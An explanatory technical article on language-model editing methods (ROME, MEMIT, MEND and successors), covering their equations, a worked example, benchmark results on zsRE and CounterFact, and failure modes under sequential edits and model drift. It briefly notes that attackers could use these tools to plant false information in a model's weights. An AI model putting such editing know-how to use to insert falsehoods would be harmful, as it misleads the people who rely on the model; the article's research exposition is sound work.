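# Locate-then-edit and meta-learned model editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND): how they work and how they fail under shifts in deployment

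## What is a model edit, and how is a good one recognised?

Model editing means changing what a trained language model outputs for a chosen input and its rewordings, without retraining the model or disturbing its other behaviour. The target is usually a fact. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell et al., 2021) gives a typical example. A model trained in 2019 might assign a higher probability to Theresa May than to her successor, Boris Johnson, when asked who the prime minister of the UK is. A good edit would make the model answer "Boris Johnson" both to this question and to "Who is the UK PM?", and leave every unrelated answer unchanged.

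Retraining on newer text would fix the answer, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) puts the training of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. Faults such as outdated facts, invented biographical details and hate speech turn up one by one after release, and some need fixing before the next training run. Developers also have a reason to keep the change small. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao et al., 2021) points out that a company may have analysed and tested a production model's predictions at length, so each accidental change to a prediction undoes some of that work.

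Safety researchers similarly want a way to correct a harmful output in a released model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) also hope that editing will make models easier to control and audit, but warn that an attacker could use the same tools to plant false information. It is doubtful how much correcting single facts can improve safety, because a model that has lost a dangerous fact can get it again from a document in its prompt.

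### The trouble with training on one example

The obvious method that needs little compute is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the new answer. It computes a loss (here, how improbable the model finds "Boris Johnson" after the question) and the gradient, which is the direction to move each weight to reduce that loss. It then adjusts the weights in small steps until the model gives the new answer. But the loss covers only this one sentence, not rewordings or other questions, so training can reduce it either by tying the new name to this exact wording or by making the name likelier everywhere.

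De Cao and colleagues observed both failures with fine-tuning. They trained a fact-checking model on one revised verdict at a time, changing only its first layer. The verdict flipped every time and the model kept 99% of its other verdicts, but only 42% of paraphrases received the new verdict, so the edit had overfit to the wording. When they changed all the layers of a question-answering model, about 98% of paraphrases followed the edit, but it spilled over to other questions, and the model kept only 68% of its other answers.

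But fine-tuning's poor reputation in model editing is partly undeserved. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that researchers tend to train a model on each edit until it has memorised it before moving to the next, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. They instead made repeated passes over a whole set of 1,000 question-and-answer edits, as in ordinary training. For one common version of fine-tuning on LLaMA-3-8B, the share of successful edits rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and success on paraphrases rose from 67% to 92%. This helps a developer who has many edits to make together, but the original difficulty remains for a single correction.

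### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two contributions and adds them to what is already there:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_i^{l}$ and $m_i^{l}$ are what the layer's attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call the feed-forward layer) add to it. Attention moves information between tokens, and in GPT-style models only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP processes each token separately. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, changing one layer's contribution affects all later layers. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's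 hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Most of the editing happens in the MLP, which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$k = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad v = W_{out}\,k$$

The input $x$ is the token's hidden state after some rescaling, and the output $v$ is the contribution $m_i^{l}$ above. Editing papers call $k$ the key and $v$ the value, and they treat the second matrix, $W_{out}$, as a store that returns the value for a given key. To change what the model recalls about a subject, an editor changes $W_{out}$ so that it returns a different value for the subject's key.

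The idea that a feed-forward layer acts as a store comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who use "key" and "value" slightly differently in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Their keys are the rows of the first matrix, each of which detects some pattern in the text, and their values are the matching vectors in the second. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

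Given their other results, "store" is a rather loose word. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 detectors in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value vector. Retrieval therefore blends hundreds of entries. This is one reason to treat the whole vector $k$ as the key, as the editors in the following sections do, rather than look for one slot that holds one fact.

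### Facts as triples

Editing papers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model should continue with the object. An edit keeps $s$ and $r$ and replaces $o$ with a new object $o^*$. Roughly, the subject provides the key, and the new value has to encode the relation and the new object.

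This idea of knowledge is narrow. It excludes procedures and mathematics, and it represents each fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note in the *Mass-Editing* paper that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

### Two ways to find the weight change

A locate-then-edit method picks the layers that seem to recall the fact and solves an equation to compute a change to their weights. The best-known examples are ROME, which writes one fact into one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads thousands of facts over several layers. Neither needs training on example edits, but both need statistics about the keys that ordinary text produces in the model.

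A learned (or meta-learned) editor is a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, that turns the fine-tuning gradient for an edit into a better weight change. Its developers first meta-train it on many example edits, adjusting it until the resulting weight changes carry over to rewordings and don't affect the model's outputs on unrelated inputs. De Cao and colleagues built an early one. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, made the idea practical for models with more than ten billion parameters.

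Some other methods, GRACE among them, leave the original weights untouched and keep the corrections in an added memory.

### Scoring an edit

Researchers judge model edits by three standard scores, each averaged over hundreds or thousands of edits. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, such as "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" Generalisation is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings of that prompt, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Specificity, or locality, is how often it keeps its old answer to prompts the edit should not affect, such as "What sports team does Messi play for?"

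An editor can buy any one of these at the expense of another, so many papers also report the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{G} + \frac{1}{P}}$$

with $E$ for efficacy, $G$ for generalisation and $P$ for specificity. A single low score pulls this mean down hard. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested two kinds of fine-tuning on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, over 2,000 edits that each replaced a true fact with a false one:

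| GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |

Plain fine-tuning also changes facts outside the edit, and the capped version overfits, much as in the earlier experiments by De Cao and colleagues. Plain fine-tuning would score a respectable 69 on an ordinary average, but its harmonic mean is barely above that of an unedited model.

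The first row shows that an unedited model scores above zero on efficacy and below 100 on specificity, so other results are more useful when compared with the model's scores before the edit.

None of the three scores directly measures whether the model still writes sensibly. After an edit that changed the musician Garth Knox's birthplace to Frankfurt, the fine-tuned GPT-J wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt" and kept repeating the word. Some studies therefore add a measure of repetition, and studies of long editing runs usually add tests of general ability.

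### zsRE and CounterFact

Two datasets supply most of the numbers in this field, and *MetaKE* (2026) still uses both.

The older one, zsRE, comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training systems to pull facts out of text. Levy, Seo and colleagues paid crowd workers to turn relations into question templates, so that "educated at" became "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?", and collected 1,192 templates for 120 relations. De Cao and colleagues chose the dataset for editing because it included human-written paraphrases, which are needed to test generalisation. Mitchell and colleagues later added a randomly drawn, unrelated question to each record to test specificity. One record pairs a question about when the Panzer 58 tank entered service with an unrelated one about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off,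 a strike in Australia.

That last question would reveal damage only if an editor had done a good deal of it. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, partly to get a sharper test. Its edits are deliberately false because earlier benchmarks often used target answers that the model already rated as likely. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two paraphrases test generalisation, and ten prompts test specificity by asking about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, which the edited model should still place there.

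The reason that neighbours make a harder test lies in the key-value picture. Suppose an edit adds $\Delta$ to the matrix $W_{out}$. Any other key $k'$ then returns

$$(W_{out} + \Delta)\,k' = W_{out}\,k' + \Delta k'$$

so the side effect on another subject is $\Delta k'$. The editor chose $\Delta$ to have a large effect on the edited subject's key. Subjects that share a property tend to lie close together in the model's internal space, and a key close to the edited one gets nearly the same push, unless the editor takes steps to prevent it. A strike in Australia probably has a key that points somewhere else entirely.

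Meng and colleagues saw this difference when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its specificity fell from 24.2 to 23.2 on zsRE, which looks harmless, but from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact.

Scores on zsRE and CounterFact are not directly comparable. Under the usual zsRE metric, an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's most probable continuation. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

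Prompt format also matters. CounterFact uses sentences to complete, while zsRE uses questions, even for its paraphrases. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that facts successfully edited in question form failed to appear 70% of the time when the prompt was a sentence to complete. A high generalisation score on zsRE may therefore mean only that the model can answer questions about the fact.

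### One edit, many at once, many in a row

The early papers mostly tested single edits. Researchers applied one edit to the original model, measured the scores, and reloaded it before trying the next, so no edit could harm another.

Batch editing makes many edits in one joint weight change. The requests must be consistent with each other, so the MEMIT paper excludes lists that assign two different objects to the same subject and relation.

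Sequential editing applies edits one after another to the same model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, define it by an update rule,

$$W_{i+1} = f(W_i,\, k_{i+1},\, v_{i+1})$$

in which the new weights depend on the current weights and on the next key and value. A sequence can also proceed in small batches: 1,000 edits in groups of 100 make ten steps. Contradictory requests are normal here, because prime ministers keep changing. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains what a single-edit test misses about this setting. Side effects too small to notice in one edit can add up over many, and a later edit can partly overwrite an earlier one.

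Deployment can differ from testing in several ways. The kind of edit may differ, which is called an edit-distribution shift. For example, developers may have trained or tuned an editor on short trivia questions, while its users want to correct passages of biography. The number of edits made at once may also differ, and a method that handles one edit well may not handle a thousand in a single weight change.

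Finally, the model itself may differ from the one the editor was prepared for. Each edit changes the weights, so by the five-hundredth edit the model has moved away from the original, which is called model drift. If the edits do enough damage, the model collapses, losing both its earlier edits and its general ability. Learned editors are exposed to drift because they were meta-trained on a particular model. Locate-then-edit methods are not trained on edits, but their statistics about ordinary keys usually come from the unedited model, so drift can affect them too.

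## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a layer?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) both change the second matrix of an MLP layer by solving a least-squares problem. ROME edits one layer so that it returns the new value exactly, while MEMIT writes many new values and only approximates each one. Both methods require choosing the layers first, usually with causal tracing, a search for the hidden states that matter most when the model recalls a fact.

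Suppose the layer is already fixed, and a developer wants GPT-2 XL to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". ROME then needs a key $k$ that stands for the Space Needle, a value $v$ that leads the model to "Paris", and a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v$ when it receives $k$. (From here on, $W$ is short for $W_{out}$.)

### Finding the key

ROME takes the key from the last token of the subject's name. Each token in a GPT-style model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so this is the earliest position at which the model has processed the whole name. In a prompt like the one above, the relation comes after the subject, so the key can identify the subject but not the relation.

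The key still depends somewhat on whatever text came before the name. To average this out, the editor has the model generate short random texts $x_j$, puts each of them in front of the subject $s$, and records the key each time:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Meng and colleagues used 20 such prefixes, half 5 tokens long and half 10 tokens long. Leaving the prefixes out lowered the overall score on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer prefixes, or three times as many, made almost no difference.

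### Finding the value

There is no formula for the value, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent. It runs the model with a trial vector $z$ in place of the MLP's output at the last subject token, leaves all the weights alone, and adjusts $z$ to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{KL}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right)$$

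$P_z$ is the model's predictions with $z$ in place, and $P$ is the untouched model's predictions. The first term is small when $P_z$ assigns high probability to the new object $o^*$ ("Paris") after the prompt $p$, whichever random prefix comes before it. The second term is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions after the prompt $p'$, "The Space Needle is a". KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the final $z$ becomes $v$.

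The second term is needed because the layer will return $v$ whenever the model processes the name, whatever the question. A vector that strongly favours "Paris" could easily lose the information that the Space Needle is a tower. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. One of their fine-tuned models, which had learned that Liberty Island is in Scotland, then described the island as a campus with a medical school.

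ROME reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. This can happen because the penalty covers only one short prompt, and a model may contain much information about a subject that doesn't show up in how it continues "*Sonic Drift 2* is a".

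### Inserting the pair

Many matrices satisfy $W'k = v$. ROME picks the one that least disturbs what the layer returns for ordinary text. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys that ordinary text produces, and let $\Delta = W' - W$ be the change. The problem is then

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta)\,k = v$$

The editor minimises the total squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys. This equals $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^T)$, where $C = K_0K_0^T$, so the editor needs only the matrix $C$, not the individual keys.

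To solve the problem, introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each entry of $v$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k^T$, and hence $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T$. Putting this back into the constraint fixes $\Lambda$:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The numerator $v - Wk$ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the layer currently returns. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) sets up the problem this way. Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that training made $W$ the best least-squares fit between the old keys and their values. Gupta and colleagues do not need that assumption because they aim only to keep the old outputs as they are, good or bad.

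$C$ is the (uncentred) covariance of ordinary keys. Its diagonal entries measure how large each component of a key tends to be, and the other entries show which components tend to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken from every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. An editor can compute it once for a layer and reuse it for every edit to that layer. $C$ is invertible only if the sample contains at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries per key, so 100,000 samples are plenty.

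ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing, after the form of the change it makes. $\Lambda$ is a column and $(C^{-1}k)^T$ is a row, so every row of their product $\Delta$ is a multiple of that one row, which makes $\Delta$ a rank-one matrix. In GPT-2 XL, an edit generally changes all of the edited matrix's roughly 10 million entries, but the 8,000 numbers in the column and the row are enough to describe the change.

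### A worked example

Take a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer currently returns $Wk = (1, 1)$, so the gap is $(0, 2)$. The first component of a key is typically twice as large as the second in this layer, since its average square is 4 and not 1. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k$ is $1.25$. That gives $\Lambda = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$, and

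$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(1,\ 0.4 + 2.6) = (1, 3)$ for $k$, as the developer wanted. The entry for the heavily used first component changed by only 0.4, while the entry for the second changed by 1.6.

An editor that ignored $C$ would split the change evenly and make the second row $(1, 2)$. This also returns $(1, 3)$, but it changes the layer's outputs on ordinary text more. The squared changes, weighted by $C$, add up to $4 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 1^2 = 5$ for the even split and $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1 \times 1.6^2 = 3.2$ for ROME's solution.

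The formula also gives the side effect on any other key $k'$:

$$\Delta k' = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^T C^{-1} k'}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The edit also changes the layer's output for every other key by some fraction of the change intended for $k$. In the example, this fraction is 20% for $(1, 0)$, 80% for $(0, 1)$, and zero for $(4, -1)$. It is 92% for $(1, 0.9)$, which is very close to the edited key. The covariance limits the effect on ordinary text on average, but it does little to protect a particular subject whose key resembles the edited one.

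### ROME's original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME in 2022 on 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J, one edit at a time.

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before any edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, capped fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

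ROME's overall score was much higher than that of any other editor in the comparison, including the learned editor MEND. Only ROME extended edits to paraphrases while leaving most neighbouring facts unchanged. Specificity in GPT-2 XL fell by less than three points from its level before the edit.

The success rates don't show how much weaker the edit was on paraphrases. The new object was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, but only 63 points more probable on paraphrases, though it was still usually the more probable of the two.

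The edits also showed up in free text. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas the model edited with MEND called him a medical scientist. The ROME-edited model also called Curie the inventor of the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues count such guesses among the method's limitations, because the edited model generates plausible but made-up details around the new fact.

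Fifteen volunteers compared passages from models edited with ROME and with capped fine-tuning, for 50 different facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. This loss of fluency was hardly visible in the automatic measure of repetition.

### From one fact to a batch

ROME's constraint covers one key. Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT to handle many, and they did it by giving up on exact insertion. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old pairs and the new ones together:

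$$W' = \arg\min_{\hat W}\ \left( \|\hat W K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \right)$$

$K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the old keys and values as columns, and $K$ and $V$ hold the new ones. At the minimum of a least-squares problem, the matrix satisfies what textbooks call the normal equation. For the original weights it is

$$W K_0K_0^T = M_0K_0^T$$

and for the new weights, with the new pairs added, it is

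$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = M_0K_0^T + VK^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown old values $M_0$ and leaves $\Delta(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = (V - WK)K^T$. Write $R = V - WK$ for the gaps between the wanted and the current values, and $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$. Then

$$\Delta = R\,K^T\,(C_0 + KK^T)^{-1}$$

The keys a model stored during training are unknown, so MEMIT estimates $C_0$ as $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^T over ordinary text. A larger $\lambda$ gives the old memories more weight relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues chose $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for GPT-J, and this is equivalent to assuming that the layer already holds 15,000 ordinary key-value pairs, each with the same weight as one new fact.

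### Exact and soft insertion

Now give MEMIT's formula the numbers from the worked example, with $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and a batch of one:

$$C_0 + kk^T = \begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.22&0.89\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer now returns $(1, 2.11)$. The second output started at 1 and should have reached 3. MEMIT moved it only five ninths of the way because moving it further would have increased the disturbance to the old keys by more than it reduced the squared error on the new one. The disturbance is about 0.99 and the remaining squared error on the new fact is about 0.79, for a total of 1.78. ROME's exact solution has no error on the new fact, but its disturbance alone is 3.2.

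For a single edit, the two methods change the matrix in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change. Let $s = k^TC_0^{-1}k$, which is 1.25 in the example. ROME divides the change by $s$ and MEMIT divides it by $1 + s$, so MEMIT covers a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the gap. If $\lambda$ were ten times larger, $s$ would fall to 0.125 and the second output would only reach 1.22. ROME's change would stay the same, because multiplying $C$ by a constant does not affect its formula. Meng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in GPT-J, where raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalisation. The overall score was best when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

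The quantity $s$ is large for keys that point in directions that are rare in ordinary text. For such keys the soft solution is close to the exact one, which may be why the difference hardly matters in some models. Gupta and colleagues compared the two formulas on 1,000 single edits, with MEMIT confined to one layer. Both methods scored 92.3 overall in GPT-J, and they scored 89.6 and 89.5 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama-2-7B the methods differed as expected. MEMIT's generalisation was five points lower than ROME's (91.7 against 96.7), and its specificity was two points higher.

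Gupta and colleagues also derived an exact method for batches, which they call EMMET:

$$\Delta = R\,(K^TC_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^TC_0^{-1}$$

With one edit, this reduces to ROME. With many edits, two subjects may have nearly the same key but need different values, which only very large weights can produce. The matrix $K^TC_0^{-1}K$ is then nearly singular, which amplifies rounding errors. To limit this, Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 to each of its diagonal entries, and the resulting method performed much like MEMIT at batch sizes up to 10,000.

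Some algebra helps explain that similarity. MEMIT's formula equals $R\,(K^TC_0^{-1}K + I)^{-1}K^TC_0^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. MEMIT is therefore EMMET with 1 added to the diagonal instead of 0.1, and changing the added number has the same effect as changing $\lambda$. This means that stabilised EMMET is MEMIT with a different weight on the old memories, and is no longer an exact method.

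### Spreading the change over layers

MEMIT also differs from ROME by spreading each edit across several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues wanted to keep the change to each matrix small, because earlier work on fine-tuning had found that smaller changes make edits more robust. This works because each layer adds its output to the same running hidden state, so six small additions can have the same effect as one large one.

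For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a vector $\delta$ that makes the model predict the new object when added to $h^8$, the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8. The target hidden state is then $z = h^8 + \delta$. This search is much like ROME's search for $v$ and also uses random prefixes, but it targets the whole hidden state rather than the output of a single MLP. Meng and colleagues cap the length of $\delta$ at three quarters of the length of the original hidden state.

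MEMIT then goes through the layers from the bottom up. At layer $l$ it computes the subjects' keys, measures how far each hidden state after layer 8 still is from its target, and gives the layer a share of that distance:

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^8}{8 - l + 1}$$

Layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter of what remains after that, and so on until layer 8 gets the rest. If each layer's update closed exactly its share of the gap, all six layers would contribute equally. The batch formula turns each layer's share into a weight change, using that layer's own $C_0$.

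After each change, MEMIT runs the model again to get fresh activations, because a change in layer 3 alters the inputs of layers 4 to 8, which changes their keys and the remaining gap. Rerunning the model also lets later layers make up for what earlier ones failed to cover. If each of the six layers covered only five ninths of its assigned share, like the small matrix above, and every change reached layer 8 intact, together they would close about 82% of the gap, compared with 56% for one layer alone.

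Spreading edits over several layers helped with large batches in some models. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to one layer, it could still handle batches of 1,024 edits in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, but using several layers worked better beyond those sizes. In Llama-2-7B, a single layer could handle only 256 edits, and using several layers did not help with larger batches.

### MEMIT's original results

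In 2022, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEMIT and fine-tuning each applied the edits all at once, while ROME had to apply them one at a time.

| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
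| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ROME's score of 50.3 is close to chance. CounterFact only compares two objects, so a model with no knowledge of the matter would get about 50 on each score. ROME also does badly on zsRE, which has a stricter metric. After 10,000 edits with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer to 21% of the edited questions and the right answer to 0.9% of the unrelated ones. With MEMIT, it gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated ones stayed at about 27%.

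The fine-tuned model's text was so repetitive that Meng and colleagues describe it as a complete failure of generation, despite fine-tuning's respectable results in the table. The model edited with MEMIT produced text about as varied as the original model's. MEMIT also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where it scored 82.0.

With only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity, which Meng and colleagues attributed to ROME's exact constraint. ROME still did well at 10 edits and began to degrade at 32.

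Some kinds of fact were harder to change than others. All the editors had difficulty changing which sport an athlete plays, for example, and for that relation MEMIT had to trade specificity against generalisation. Mixing two kinds of fact in one batch did no harm, since the score for the mixture was close to the average of the two separate scores.

CounterFact consists of falsehoods, so Meng and colleagues also tried MEMIT on some true facts. They edited GPT-J to add the constellations of 289 stars, which raised its accuracy from 53% to 86%. They also used MEMIT to insert the results of the November 2022 US elections a few days after the vote. Every edit succeeded, and the edited model gave the new answer for 94% of the paraphrased prompts.

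### What the method leaves out

Both methods are limited to facts in triple form, and because they store each fact under its subject's key, each direction of a fact needs a separate edit. An edit to "Tim Cook is CEO of" changes what the layer returns for Tim Cook's key. The prompt "The CEO of Apple is" doesn't mention Cook, so the layer receives Apple's key and returns roughly what it did before. The MEMIT paper also excludes spatial and temporal reasoning, linguistic knowledge and symmetric relations, which don't obviously belong under a single subject's key.

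A related weakness is that neither formula ensures that facts that depend on the edited one also change. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the country it stands in should change too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) addresses this by choosing the targets for the edited fact and the facts around it together.

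One possible reason for this weakness is that editing doesn't remove the old fact from the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for the old fact using a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that deletes selected entries of the edited matrix. They trained a single mask on thousands of edits to make the old object more probable than the new one again, then applied it to edits that were not in the training set. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 10% of the matrix reversed 82% of the new ROME edits. For MEMIT, deleting 4.5% of one layer's matrix reversed 74%. Reversal rates for two newer models, LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5, ranged from 68% to 79%.

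The mask had never seen these facts, so it could hardly have supplied the old answers, and the model must still have held them. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than overwrite them. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers concentrate on it, which drowns out the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for the facts written by ROME. Applying the mask before the edit, so that the editor could not use the masked entries, lowered the success rate from 98% to 38%.

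ROME changes what one layer returns for one key and leaves every other layer unchanged. If the model can also recall the fact by other routes, the edit doesn't affect those routes, and the model may well use one of them to answer a question about a related fact.

### Edits that fall short

*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) names two ways an edit can fail. In UnderEdit, the model keeps its old answer. In OverEdit, the edit succeeds but also changes neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. One of the paper's examples changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda. The model shows UnderEdit if it still answers "Apple" for the iPad, and OverEdit if it also answers "Honda" for the iPhone 11.

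Both are more common than you would expect from the usual CounterFact scores. Baghel and colleagues also report accuracy, a stricter measure that, as on zsRE, counts only the most probable continuation. When they made 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, 93% succeeded by the usual measure, but accuracy was 79% on the edited prompts and 22% on paraphrases.

UnderEdit could arise because the search finds a poor target or because the weight change fails to reach a good one. Baghel and colleagues address both by repeating the whole procedure on the edited model until the new weights make the new object about as easy to predict as the ideal hidden state does. In an example they traced through GPT-J, the target changed little between rounds and most of the improvement came from repeating the weight change, so that stage seems to have been the main problem.

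The same happens in the worked example, where each pass of MEMIT's formula closes five ninths of the remaining gap, so the second output goes from 2.11 to 2.60 to 2.82. Each pass also penalises changes to the outputs of the matrix it starts from, which include the side effects of the previous pass, and nothing pulls the model back towards the original. Repeated passes should therefore make more edits succeed but also damage more neighbouring facts.

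That is what happened, as these accuracy figures for batches of 1,000 CounterFact edits show:

| Model and editor | Passes | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 |
| | 4 | 99.7 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 1 | 96.3 | 52.7 | 81.0 |
| | 3 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 1 | 94.7 | 50.3 | 76.0 |
| | 3 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 67.3 |

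AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, tries to protect existing knowledge by confining its changes to directions in which ordinary keys have almost no component, but it still lost specificity. PMET, another variant of MEMIT, gained the most, with efficacy in GPT-2 XL rising from 22% to 99% over ten passes. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, a second pass damaged the whole model, and efficacy fell from 92% to 14%.

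Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, trace failed edits to the way MEMIT divides the intended change to the hidden state among layers. They ran the model with each layer's share added at that layer alone and measured how much the probability of the new object rose. The rise was nearly 1 at the last edited layer, less than 0.7 at every earlier layer, and less than 0.1 at the first. When they computed a separate change for each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

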